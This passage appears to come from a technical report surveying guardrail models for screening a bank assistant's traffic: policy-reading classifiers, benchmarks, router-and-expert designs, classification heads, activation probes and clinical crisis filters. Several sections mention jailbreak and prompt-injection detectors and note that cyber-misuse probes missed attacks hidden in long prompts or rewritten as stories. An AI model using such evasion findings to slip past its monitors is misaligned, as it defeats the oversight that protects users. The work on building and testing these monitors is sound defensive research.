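The comparison is a little unfair to examples, because they came from Bluesky's past decisions, and the researchers considered about one in six of those decisions wrong in the sample of labelled posts. The researchers also left the detailed rules out of the prompts with examples to save space, so the study doesn't test the combination OpenAI recommends, which is a page of rules with a few borderline examples.

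Some disagreements between the models arose because the policy doesn't determine a right answer, a problem that a better model can't fix. Two of the researchers independently judged which label was better where Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 differed, and their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.27).

### Testing whether the verdict follows the policy

A model can do well on an ordinary benchmark by flagging whatever looks harmful. Researchers test whether it uses the policy by changing the rule and keeping the content the same.

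Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with images in *PolicyShiftGuard*. Their benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, has 265 images and 28 policies for different settings. For example, one policy might allow nudity in medical teaching material, while a policy for a family product blocks it everywhere. Each image appears with seven or eight sets of policies on average, and nearly every image is allowed under some and blocked under others. To label the images, three models recorded facts about each one, such as whether it shows a real weapon, and a program applied the rules to the majority answer. People who took the test were right 88% to 90% of the time.

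Song and colleagues report F1 and a policy-shift score, which credits a model only when it correctly handles a change of verdict on the same image.

| Model | F1 | Policy-shift score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion parameters) | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| PolicyShiftGuard (7 billion) | 0.77 | 0.72 |

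The small Qwen model had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4, so a bank that looked only at F1 would have chosen it. That would have been the wrong choice, because the model almost never changed its verdict correctly. Its accuracy was 51%, about what it would get by flagging nearly everything.

The researchers trained their own model, PolicyShiftGuard, on pairs of policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image. Its accuracy still fell from 86% on the kinds of policy it was trained on to 70% on new kinds, and a smaller version fell from 87% to 61%. Newer models have since replaced the general models in the comparison and may do better.

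Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran a similar test on text in *LPG*. They took conversations that broke a policy and deleted only the rule each one broke, so the correct verdict changed to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard did so in only 36%. With the whole policy deleted, all three models called almost everything safe. DynaGuard evidently responds to whether there is a policy, but often not to the particular rules in it.

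The order of the rules also mattered. Rearranging them lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%. Qwen3-4B with reasoning kept the same average accuracy, but its verdicts on the same item agreed across orderings only 89% of the time. Li and colleagues were building a competitor to DynaGuard, and their deletion test assumes that the labels list every rule a conversation breaks. Even so, reordering the rules shouldn't lower accuracy this much.

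These tests support using reasoning more strongly than Capital One's averages do. On PolicyShiftBench, reasoning raised the policy-shift score of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.19 to 0.30, but increased the time per image from 0.12 to 13 seconds. Reasoning may help most when a rule conflicts with what the model would otherwise flag. A rule on investment advice is one example, because a model that doesn't apply it would treat "Should I buy this fund today?" as harmless. Even so, *SingGuard* reports an accuracy of only 0.74 under changed rules in its slowest mode, compared with 0.65 for a general model, and these are the makers' own figures.

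The bank can run this kind of test without new labels by sending the same requests twice, once with a policy that forbids investment advice and once with a policy that allows it. If the guardrail still flags "Should I buy this fund today?" under the second policy, it is reacting to the subject rather than the policy.

### The price of long policies and changed wording

Every rule the bank adds makes each check more expensive. Bluesky's reconstructed policy has 3,014 words, or roughly 4,000 tokens. At Groq's price for gpt-oss-safeguard, processing it a million times costs about $300, compared with $37.50 for a policy of 500 tokens. Meta's published policy has 26,298 words and would cost about $2,600 for the same number of checks. Discounts for repeated text can reduce these costs. Larger general models cost far more. Running the full Bluesky policy on 4,000 posts cost up to $49 with Gemini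 and $63 with GPT-5.6, or between $12,000 and $16,000 per million posts, including images.

Long policies can also reduce accuracy. In the tests by Hoover and colleagues, the general model Qwen3 became less accurate as policies grew from a single rule to more than 40. The bank would probably get more accurate results by giving the model only the rules that apply to a given product than by giving it the whole compliance manual.

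Wording is harder to control. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite earlier research in which small changes in phrasing produced inconsistent verdicts. In the Bluesky study, 95% to 96% of a model's verdicts stayed the same when the researchers changed how much of the policy they included. The other 4% to 5% changed, which is a lot for a bank that can block no more than 1% of harmless requests. An edit meant to clarify one exception could be enough to reach that limit, so each new version needs testing before customers use it.

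### Hidden reasoning, scores and many questions at once

Several newer guardrails are designed to keep the flexibility of a written policy without the delay of written reasoning. LPG, built by Li and colleagues, replaces that reasoning with ten "latent tokens", internal states that the model passes back to itself without turning them into words. A larger model first wrote out its reasoning on about 40,000 training examples, covering what the user wants, which rules are relevant, and the verdict. Li and colleagues used this material to train one model to reason in writing, then trained LPG to reach similar internal states without writing out the reasoning. LPG produces only a short verdict, such as "unsafe, policy 3".

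LPG's makers report that it has an average accuracy of 84.5% and runs about 11 times as fast as Qwen3-4B with written reasoning. They measured speed on one item at a time, so the advantage could differ on a busy server. With LPG, the bank would still learn which rule a request had broken, but a compliance officer could no longer read why.

Mistral's Shieldstral, released in August 2026, produces no reasoning. It has 3 billion parameters and fits on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*. The bank would supply some context, the text to check, and a yes-or-no question such as "Does this message recommend buying or selling an investment?" The model returns a score, computed in much the same way as Granite Guardian's.

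*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a training set of about 54.1 million examples, 4.4 million of which are meant to teach fine distinctions. For these, a language model rewrote a harmless text so that it broke one rule but not a closely related one, and Shieldstral had to answer "yes" when asked about the first rule and "no" when asked about the second. The paper reports an F1 of 0.91 on a test of similar pairs in 52 narrow categories.

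Shieldstral did much worse in the Bluesky study. It answers one question at a time, so Majumdar and colleagues had to call it once per label, ten times per post, including the policy each time. They counted a post as harmful if any score reached the default threshold of 0.5. Shieldstral caught 96% of the violations among the random posts but flagged 34% of all posts, and only 7% of its flags were correct. A general Mistral model with the same policy flagged about 10% of posts.

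Part of the problem is that false alarms add up across the ten questions, as they would across the bank's own filters. If the questions produced errors independently, a false-positive rate of about 4% on each would flag a third of harmless posts. The makers' test would not have revealed this because its negative examples are mostly harmful texts of a different kind, such as a kidnapping paired with a question about physical violence, whereas nearly everything on Bluesky is harmless. A higher threshold for each label might have prevented many of the false alarms.

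*How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) warns against this habit of using 0.5 without checking it. The paper is about "decision models", a recent group of fast, cheap models that return a score or a choice instead of text. TypeSafe's Jev was the first to become popular, and OpenAI, Perplexity and Cloudflare have since released others. Companies are also considering them as guardrails. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Geada, Misiura and Cyril, 2026), from the software company Red Hat, compares Jev with Red Hat's own guardrails on safety, cost and delay.

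With twelve rules, the bank would need twelve calls per request to most of these models. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) presents a model that answers many policy questions in one pass. Answers to questions in the same prompt usually affect each other, so a "yes" on tax advice might raise the score for investment advice. Zentropi trained the model to keep its answers independent. The model gives its answers directly after processing the prompt, without generating any text, and its software processes a fixed policy once and reuses the result for later requests.

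On Zentropi's own benchmark of how well models follow changed policies, CoPE-B-S1 scored 0.766, compared with 0.634 for the company's previous text model. Zentropi suggests re-running uncertain decisions one at a time before taking a sensitive action, so asking the questions together probably reduces accuracy somewhat. If independent tests confirm the results, the bank could add a thirteenth rule for little more than the cost of processing the rule's text.

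### The work that remains

If the bank writes a policy, it doesn't have to collect training examples and fine-tune a model, or repeat both when the rule changes. For the first filter, however, a written policy cuts labelling time by only about a fifth. The bank avoids about 17 hours of checking 1,000 training examples, but at the same pace it still needs about 62 hours to label the 3,600 harmless items and 100 violations for a proper test.

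Published results can't replace these tests, partly because guardrail models have no common standard of evaluation, according to Artificial Analysis. The bank also needs a separate set of examples for improving the policy's wording. If it edits the policy until every test case comes out right, the final score will be too high, as it would be for a classifier tested on its training data. A few hundred borderline cases would be a reasonable start, and labelling 300 takes about five hours.

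Deciding what the rule means is still the harder work. If a customer asks which of two funds is less risky, one compliance officer might call the answer a fact and another a recommendation. Once they agree, the bank can record the decision in a sentence of its written policy and see which other verdicts change.

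## Experiments: one shared model for many risks

The bank could also train one model to score all twelve risks at once, which would cost little more to run than a single filter. But when the bank adds a thirteenth risk, it may, depending on the design, have to train only a small new part or retrain the whole model and test all thirteen categories again.

### Interference and forgetting

When categories share a model, training adjusts the same parameters for all of them, so a change that helps one category can hurt another. A model can also lose old skills when developers later train it only on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three kinds of remedy: replaying old examples during the new training, penalising changes to the parameters that matter most for old tasks, and giving the new task its own parameters.

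Forgetting can be severe. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on several tasks in turn. Training on medical questions cut its accuracy on school maths problems by 32.5 percentage points. Choosing the new training examples more carefully reduced the average drop on earlier tasks from 18.5 points to 4.3. These tasks tested general skills rather than safety categories, so the effect on a guardrail might be larger or smaller.

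### RouteGuard: a router and five experts

One way to limit interference is to divide the risks among several small models. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes RouteGuard, which has five such models, called experts. Each covers one domain: agent safety (unauthorised actions by AI agents), cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct, or social risks such as hate speech. A router first identifies the domains relevant to a conversation. The experts for those domains then list the categories that the conversation violates, and the system combines their lists. If the router identifies no relevant domain, the system treats the conversation as safe without running any of the experts.

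Each expert is a fine-tuned Qwen3Guard model with 0.6 billion parameters. The router is also a Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion.

To test the system, the researchers built GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 conversations from nine public datasets, relabelled under one list of 15 categories. Human annotators decided the cases on which three language models disagreed. More than a third of the unsafe conversations fall into several categories.

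The table compares the small experts with single models that the researchers fine-tuned on all the categories. It shows average F1 over the categories in each domain.

| Domain | Expert (0.6 billion parameters) | Single model (0.6 billion) | Single model (8 billion) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent safety | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Physical harm | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
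| Non-violent misconduct | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Social risks | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The expert does much better than the single model on agent safety, and making the single model much bigger barely reduces the gap. The researchers attribute the gap to interference, but the single model also has a harder job, since it must list every violated category in one answer and may leave some out. On social risks, the larger single models did better than the expert, perhaps because judging hate speech or misinformation takes more general knowledge. Investment advice, like agent safety violations, breaks a specialised rule without sounding harmful, so it might also benefit from its own expert, but nobody has tested this.

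Most of the advantage disappears in the complete system. With the 8-billion-parameter router, RouteGuard had an average F1 of 0.710 over all 15 categories, compared with 0.705 for a single model of the same size as the router. Some categories are so rare that a few verdicts could account for this difference. For example, only 70 conversations in the collection have child abuse as their sole violation. With the smallest router, the gain was larger (0.678 against 0.627), but RouteGuard was slightly worse than the single model at the simpler task of separating safe from unsafe conversations.

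The router matters a great deal because an expert can't catch a violation that never reaches it. Average F1 fell to 0.58 when a simple classifier did the routing for the same five experts.

The test conversations behind all these results came from the same sources as the training data. Mo and colleagues also withheld two sources completely, and on those RouteGuard's average F1 fell to 0.30. Part of this drop may be an artefact, since the average covers all 15 categories and the withheld sources probably contain few examples of some, such as agent safety. But F1 for separating safe from unsafe conversations also fell, from 0.91 to 0.66. A fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 scored about the same on the withheld sources, with 0.66 on that task and 0.29 across the categories. For a bank whose customers write differently from the people in public datasets, having training examples that resemble its own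 traffic would matter much more than the choice between one model and several.

### Adding domains one at a time

Mo and colleagues also simulated the arrival of new risks by introducing the five domains one at a time, starting with agent safety. Each time, they trained a new expert for RouteGuard, left the old experts unchanged, and updated the router with a 20% sample of the data from all the domains so far. For comparison, they fine-tuned single models on one domain after another. The single models got worse at naming the right category as the domains accumulated, while RouteGuard kept more of its accuracy.

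The comparison favours RouteGuard because its router received old examples, while the single models apparently trained only on the new domain. Replaying the same 20% sample to a single model is an obvious remedy for forgetting and might have closed much of the gap. The researchers describe the test as a practical setting in which some old data is available, not as a test of learning without it.

By the fifth domain, the 20% sample would be about 4,100 conversations, going by the size of the collection. The bank therefore has to keep its old training data, which may include customers' messages that its privacy rules require it to delete. It also has to retest the old categories because, although the old experts haven't changed, the updated router may now send a tax question to the investment expert or to no expert. The bank can reuse its labelled test items, so most of the work is running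 the tests and finding out why results for a category got worse.

### Iris Content Guard: fourteen scores in one pass

Other developers use one model for many risks. Iris Content Guard, released by the AI company Reflection in November 2026, scores a request or an answer in 14 categories at once. It learned its makers' policy during training, so it doesn't read one when it scores text, and it doesn't write any text itself. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) cut a 32-layer language model down to its first 18 layers, which were more useful for detecting violations than the full model. They then replaced the part that produces words with two small output layers, one for requests and one for answers. The resulting model has 28.7 billion parameters but uses only 3.2 billion for each token.

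Iris's training data consists of 60,361 records labelled by a panel of language models and 106,978 unlabelled records. The panel's labels mostly matched those of human annotators. For each unlabelled record, a larger "teacher" model supplied a probability for each category, and Iris learned to reproduce these probabilities.

The categories overlap, so a message labelled as fraud may also describe an illegal activity, even if the label doesn't mention it. Treating the missing label as a "no" would train the model to classify fraud as legal. Ovalle and colleagues therefore masked the missing labels, so they had no effect on training. The model still needed examples of harmful text that did *not* belong to a category, so each harmful record got at most one explicit "no", in a category that rarely occurs together with the record's own. No category received more of these than it had violations,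 which kept the model from learning to answer "no" to everything in rare categories. Safe records counted as "no" in all 14 categories.

The researchers compared Iris with models given the same policy as text, setting each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items. They report compute relative to Iris's.

| Model | F1 on requests at default setting | Harmful requests caught, 5% limit | Harmful requests caught, 10% limit | Harmful answers caught, 5% limit | Compute |
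|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Iris Content Guard | 0.888 | 79% | 89% | 93% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.885 | 47% | 87% | 31% | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.8 (27 billion parameters) | 0.861 | 66% | 84% | 40% | 14.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) | 0.765 | 66% | 75% | 35% | 3.0 |
| Shieldstral | 0.735 | 40% | 55% | 66% | 2.0 |

DeepSeek's model nearly matches Iris's F1 on requests, but it catches far fewer violations at the 5% limit. When a model writes out its reasoning first, its scores usually cluster near 0 and 1. At its default setting, DeepSeek's model flags 8.6% of safe requests. Many of these have nearly the same score as real violations, so a threshold high enough to let them pass also lets many violations pass. Qwen3.8 did better at the 5% limit when it reasoned less, catching 71% of harmful requests and 57% of harmful answers, which fits this explanation.

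At a 10% limit, DeepSeek's model nearly catches up with Iris on requests. The bank's filters, however, can block only 1% of harmless requests between them. Well-spread scores would probably matter even more at that limit, but Ovalle and colleagues report detection only at 5% and 10%.

The benchmark also favours Iris because its labels follow the policy Iris was trained on. On four public sets of requests with their original labels, Iris averaged an F1 of 0.816, just behind Shieldstral's 0.819. The researchers then removed the 16% of requests whose labels conflicted with Iris's policy, as judged by two other language models. Iris rose to 0.941 and Shieldstral to 0.874. Iris's score therefore depends heavily on whether the labels match its makers' policy. A bank with different rules could edit the policy it gives Shieldstral, but it would have to retrain Iris.

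### What a fifteenth category would require

None of Iris's 14 categories covers investment advice. Reflection has released the model's weights, so the bank could add another output and fine-tune the model on its own examples. To limit how much the model forgets about the existing categories, the bank would need to include examples of them in the training data, probably from some of the public datasets that Reflection used.

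Masking would reduce the labelling work, because nobody would have to check whether each old harmful record also contains investment advice. But the bank would still have to search the safe records for financial questions and either relabel them or mask the new category for them. For example, "Should I buy this fund today?" is safe under Iris's policy, so the original training method would count it as a "no" in every category, including the new one.

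Reflection trained the whole model and its output layers together. If the bank did the same, every score could change, including those for self-harm and fraud. It would have to test all 15 categories again for both requests and answers, and probably choose new thresholds. It could avoid this by leaving the model unchanged and training only the new output layer for investment advice, but the model might not represent investment advice well enough for a single layer to detect it.

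### Separate heads on a frozen model

The guardrail in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from Ant Group's SingGuard Team, follows this approach. It detects attacks on AI agents, such as prompt injection, theft of confidential data and dangerous use of tools. The team fine-tuned a language model on synthetic examples of these risks and then froze its parameters. They then trained seven classification heads on top of it, five for requests and two for answers. Each head takes the model's internal state at the last token as input and passes it through a layer of 64 units.

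Adding a head doesn't change the other heads' scores, because the heads share no trainable parameters. The bank would only have to test the new head and check the total number of false alarms.

A head still needs training data. The smallest training set, for leaks of sensitive information, had 6,287 violations and 18,861 counterexamples. The counterexamples were a mix of hard negatives, violations of other categories and ordinary harmless texts. Violations of other categories are easy to overlook, but without tax advice labelled "no", a head for investment advice might flag any financial advice.

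The team trained a new head for ordinary harmful content, such as hate speech and violence, to test whether the frozen model could support an unrelated risk. Its F1 was 0.865 on requests and 0.871 on answers, about 0.01 below the best of 13 other models on each. This is encouraging, but the original training data of language models contains a lot of violence and hate speech, so the result is weaker evidence that the frozen model could support a rule specific to one bank.

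The team also added heads to a frozen Llama Guard 3, which raised its F1 on their own request benchmark from 0.68 to 0.85. Recall rose from 53% to 94%, but precision fell from 95% to about 78%, which implies that the share of harmless requests it flagged rose from about 2% to 23%. The team's own 9-billion-parameter model, with heads trained on the same data, flagged about 5% of harmless requests and caught 99% of violations, but it had already been fine-tuned on these risks. A head can use only information the frozen model already represents, which may not be enough for an unfamiliar risk.

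Even the team's own model did worse on requests from other sources. Judging by its precision and recall on a benchmark adapted from five public datasets, it flagged about 37% of the harmless items. Those items came from tests of agent security and probably look more like attacks than a bank's ordinary traffic does. Still, the team acknowledges that its results on the other two benchmarks may be inflated, because it built the taxonomy, the training data and both benchmarks.

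Adding heads hardly affects speed. When the team increased the number from 5 to 50,000 on its smallest model, the time per request rose from 45 to 54 milliseconds. False alarms would become a problem long before 50,000 heads. If a thousand heads each wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests and their errors were independent, together they would flag 63% of those requests.

### Category names as input

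A small encoder can also take its categories as text. Opir, the family of guardrails that Stepanov and Smechov timed, reads the request together with a list of candidate labels and scores each label. The list can change with each request, so the bank could add "investment advice" without any training. Stepanov and Smechov trained the larger Opir models on a taxonomy of 996 labels, 24 of which describe kinds of harmless content.

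A label holds much less information than a policy, however, and has no room for exceptions such as explaining a fund's fees. Adding a label may also slightly change the scores of the others, because the encoder processes them all together. The smallest Opir models, with fewer than 100 million parameters, only separate safe from unsafe text, so they would not help with a new category. The bank could try a label in an afternoon and fine-tune the model if the results were poor.

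### Probes on the assistant itself

All the designs so far need a second model to read the text, whereas a probe reads the activations of the bank's own assistant, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token as it processes a request. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained probes with 12.6 million parameters on the last layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The probes ran in under a millisecond, while the model typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds to answer. On Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset, one probe had an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.77 for Llama Guard 3, but it had the advantage of training on examples from the same dataset.

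Google DeepMind has tried probes on a much larger scale. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They scored each method by a weighted error rate in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. Their chosen probe had an error rate of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt, but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When the probe handled the clear cases and passed about 8% of requests to Flash, the error rate was lower than for either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

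These probes were hard to build, though cheap to run. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts, because the harmless text outweighed the few harmful lines. The chosen probe instead looks for the short stretch of text with the highest score, and it missed only 3%. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive. The chosen probe still missed 42% of the attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, twice as many as Flash did.

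Probes can also need a lot of labelled data. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes Reflection's probe for its 501-billion-parameter model Beam. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, but the team trained it on more than a million labelled passages from some 52,000 conversations, and accuracy was still improving at the end. In the team's tests, the probe caught 93% of harmful passages, while a large language model reading the text caught 73%. The probe covers one policy on one model, and Alfano and colleagues write that other risks, such as biological weapons, will need their own data, policies and tests.

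Even a tiny probe can slow a busy server. With 64 simultaneous users, Reflection's probe reduced the output of four graphics processors by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Moving the probe to a fifth processor cut the loss to 0.6% but required 25% more hardware. Part of the delay came from holding back each token until the probe had scored it.

A probe needs the assistant's activations, so the bank can use one if it runs a downloadable model on its own machines. If it rents the assistant through an API, it would need to use a separate guardrail or rely on whatever probes the provider offers.

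### When the assistant changes

A probe learns what particular activations mean inside one model. In another model, the same position in the list of activations can mean something else, and the list may be a different length. If the bank replaces its assistant, it has to rebuild all its probes. It can reuse its labelled examples, but it must run them through the new assistant to record the activations, then retrain the probes, choose new thresholds and test everything again. A guardrail that reads text needs no retraining, although the bank should still check it on the new assistant's answers.

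An update to the same model may do less damage. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested unchanged probes for four risks on updated versions of two models. Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's ROC-AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for personal information degraded most, while those that distinguished dangerous requests from harmless lookalikes still worked well.

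Some probes still work after even larger changes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes from four base models still worked on models derived from those base models. Alpman (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between 30 pairs of models by comparing the models' activations on neutral, unlabelled text, and found that the simplest type of probe transferred best.

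After a model update, a probe can still rank harmful requests above harmless ones but block far too many customers. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then applied 16 public model updates, testing two of them on a second dataset. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although ROC-AUC never changed by more than 0.006. An update can raise all the scores, which keeps their order but pushes many harmless prompts over the threshold.

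This is fairly easy to fix. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold from their scores, which brought the false-positive rate back to about 1% without any new labels. Duan instead recommends mapping the new model's activations back onto the old ones. This restored the ranking in Duan's tests, but when Shire and Kim tried similar repairs, the false-positive rate often stayed far from its target. So after each update, the bank should at least rerun its harmless test prompts. It should also rerun its known violations, because a new threshold can change recall.

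### The work for each new risk

Every design in the table needs a written definition of the new risk and labelled examples to test it. The second column lists the additional work.

| Design | Additional work for a new risk | Running cost | Effect on existing categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model retrained as a whole, such as Iris Content Guard | Collect training examples, replay old ones and retrain the model | One pass for all categories | Any score can change, so all categories need retesting and perhaps new thresholds |
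| Router and experts, such as RouteGuard | Train a small expert and update the router with a sample of old data | The router reads everything; experts read only what it forwards | Old experts stay the same, but the router may misdirect old risks |
| Separate heads on a frozen model, such as SingGuard-NSFA | Collect training examples, including violations of other categories, and train one head | One pass, plus almost nothing for each head | Old scores stay the same, but total false alarms can rise |
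| Encoder with labels as input, such as Opir | Write a label, and fine-tune if it performs poorly | One pass of a small model; more labels mean more text to process | Other labels' scores may change slightly |
| Probes on the assistant | Collect training examples, record activations and train one probe | Very low, with some delay on busy servers | Old scores stay the same until the assistant changes, when every probe needs a new threshold or rebuilding |

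## Accounts by teams that built filters: the work and the skills

Experiments on guardrails usually start with a definition and a set of labelled examples, but a company that needs a new filter has to produce both. Several teams have described how they did this, and the most detailed accounts come from IBM and from makers of filters for mental-health chatbots. A chatbot that must recognise a suicidal user has a similar problem to the bank's assistant. The messages it must catch are rare, harmless messages on the same subject are common, and it takes a specialist to tell them apart.

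### IBM's library of detectors

In 2024, IBM Research trained a separate small classifier for each risk, as the bank is considering doing. Achintalwar and colleagues describe ten of these "detectors", for harms including open and implied hate speech, jailbreaks, off-limits topics and claims that a source document doesn't support.

To reduce running costs, the team used software to search for an efficient model design. The resulting model had about 30 million parameters and kept 95% of the accuracy of a model like the standard BERT. It ran seven times as fast on an ordinary processor and twice as fast on a graphics processor. But the team built most of the detectors, including the one for implied hate, from the standard BERT, which is several times larger.

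Before training, the team had to confirm through an internal clearance process that IBM could legally use each dataset in a commercial product. Public datasets existed for some harms, but almost none covered stigma. The team therefore took a list of stigmas from psychology research, used a language model to write sentences about the affected groups, and labelled the sentences by hand. One was "People from other countries do not have the same values as us." Whether this is stigmatising depends on who says it and why, which the annotators couldn't know.

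IBM then put three detectors, for open hate, implied hate and stigma, into an internal tool for trying out language models. The tool had more than 25,000 users, who found that the implied-hate detector often flagged harmless text. When the team ran that detector on about 5,000 harmless texts from another collection, it flagged 85% of them. The team tried several fixes.

| Repair | Harmless texts flagged | Drawback |
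|---|---:|---|
| None | 85% | |
| Add similar harmless texts to the training data | 5% | May work only on this kind of text |
| Raise the threshold to 0.7 | 22% | May miss more hate speech |
| Raise the threshold and average five detectors | 10% | May miss more hate speech, and needs five times the computing |

Raising the threshold took by far the least work of the repairs and removed about three quarters of the false alarms, assuming the original threshold was the usual 0.5. But the paper doesn't report how much hate speech the detector misses at 0.7. The 5% figure is also uncertain, because other results in the paper imply a false-positive rate of 32% on the same collection, for a detector that had also trained on such texts, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

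The team also let the detector abstain when its prediction was uncertain. On a hate-speech test set, it abstained on 38% of the items. Precision on the rest rose from 66% to 74%, while recall fell from 68% to 66%. A company using this method would still have to decide whether to block the items the detector abstained on, let them pass or send them to a second check.

A few other detectors were overconfident in the same way. The team also found its detectors did poorly on long answers, because most of the training examples were short. A bank with twelve separate classifiers might have to find and fix problems like these in each one.

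In December 2024, many of the same researchers released Granite Guardian, which covers many risks with a single model and lets developers add another risk by writing a definition of it. Even its smaller version, with 2 billion parameters, is more than 60 times the size of IBM's compact detector, so each check takes more computing. General language models had improved in the meantime, so IBM's move to a single model is only weak evidence that separate detectors cost too much to maintain.

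Granite Guardian still needed a lot of human labelling. Padhi and colleagues sent about 10,000 pairs of requests and answers to a data company, where three people labelled each pair.

### Turning clinical judgment into rules

Verily, a health technology company, built a filter to detect psychiatric crises in messages to a chatbot. Nelson, Wong and colleagues describe it in a 2025 preprint, *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, which preceded a 2026 article in *npj Digital Medicine*. They worked with clinical experts to choose eight kinds of crisis: suicide, self-harm, abuse, neglect, psychosis, eating disorders, substance misuse and violence towards others. They used a GPT-type model with detailed instructions instead of training a classifier. The model first checks whether a message shows a crisis and then identifies which kind.

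To test it, they used language models to write 1,800 messages, half of them crisis messages, and two licensed clinicians labelled each one. The filter caught 99% of the crisis messages and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation service caught 42% of the crisis messages. An NVIDIA guardrail caught 76% but also flagged 24% of the harmless messages. Neither was built to cover all eight kinds of crisis.

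The two clinicians agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.99), which suggests that the test was easy. In 91% of the crisis messages the writer stated the danger outright, as in "I want to kill myself", and the harmless messages were about things like appointments and insurance. The filter did worse on 794 human-written messages from an NVIDIA dataset. It still caught 98% of the crises but flagged 14% of the harmless messages.

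This difference matters a great deal when crises are rare. If 2% of messages were crises, about 72% of the filter's alerts would be correct based on the first test's results, but only about 12% based on the second's. A clinic that had seen only the first result would hire far too few people to review the alerts.

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, gave clinicians more control over the rules themselves. The clinicians were two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology. The researchers first drafted four checks on a chatbot's reply from published guidelines:

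- In a crisis, the reply must include a recognised emergency number.
- If the user's distress is moderate or worse, the reply must suggest seeing a professional.
- The reply must never give a dose or instructions for taking a medicine that it names.
- In conversations about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not encourage the behaviour or give a numeric target, such as a calorie limit.

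The trainees then read 94 user messages separately and recorded each one's type of crisis, its severity and the checks that applied, with comments on difficult cases. Their disagreements showed where the draft was unclear. For example, one message raised the question of whether "self-harm" includes people who injure themselves without wanting to die. One trainee decided in writing that it does, so replies in such conversations must include an emergency number. The trainee also decided that disordered eating alone doesn't require one.

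To make the rules checkable, the researchers broke them into sixteen facts, such as whether the user mentions a means of suicide and whether the reply names a medicine. A language model determines fifteen of them, and a simple text search checks whether the reply contains 988 or 911, the US crisis and emergency numbers. Ordinary code then applies the rules. The facts can combine in 393,216 ways, few enough for the researchers to check them all and confirm that each leads to exactly one outcome.

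A bank could break down its own rule in this way, into facts such as whether the reply names a particular product, whether it recommends buying, selling or holding it, and whether it refers to the customer's circumstances. If the filter wrongly blocked a reply, a compliance officer could see which fact the model got wrong.

The results were poor, however. The researchers tested the system on 500 health-related prompts that resemble harmful ones but that most guardrails in a panel had judged harmless. After they revised the rules and the questions to the model, the system blocked 16% of replies, up from 6%. The new rules caused only 6 of the 50 extra blocks. The rest came from the reworded questions, which led the model to answer "undetermined" more often about acute distress. The system treats any "undetermined" answer as dangerous. The researchers chose this default, but the trainees agreed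 to keep it after seeing how many replies it blocked.

Only 11% of the replies passed unchanged, and Lyu and colleagues write that the system isn't ready for users. They also gave the same language model the rules as text and had it judge replies directly, as a policy-reading guardrail would. This direct method wrongly marked an emergency number as required in 23 of 81 cases, while the fact-based system did so in 39. Each method missed 2 of the 13 real violations. The direct method took 4 seconds per reply instead of 14. But in a larger sample, it flagged an emergency number as missing from 55 of 65 replies that already contained one, and nobody could trace that mistake to a particular fact.

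### When labellers disagree

*MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sword Health, a digital health company, had three licensed psychologists label 1,134 user messages from simulated therapy conversations. All three agreed on 94.4% of the messages, but about 96% of the messages were safe, so people who labelled almost everything "safe" would also agree most of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, was only 0.57. The psychologists disagreed on about 64 messages, more than the 42 or so that the majority labelled unsafe.

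Agreement varies widely between tasks. The measures in this table aren't directly comparable, but they show which kinds of judgment were hard.

| Judgment | Who judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---:|
| Is this message a psychiatric crisis? (Verily's own messages) | Two clinicians | kappa 0.99 |
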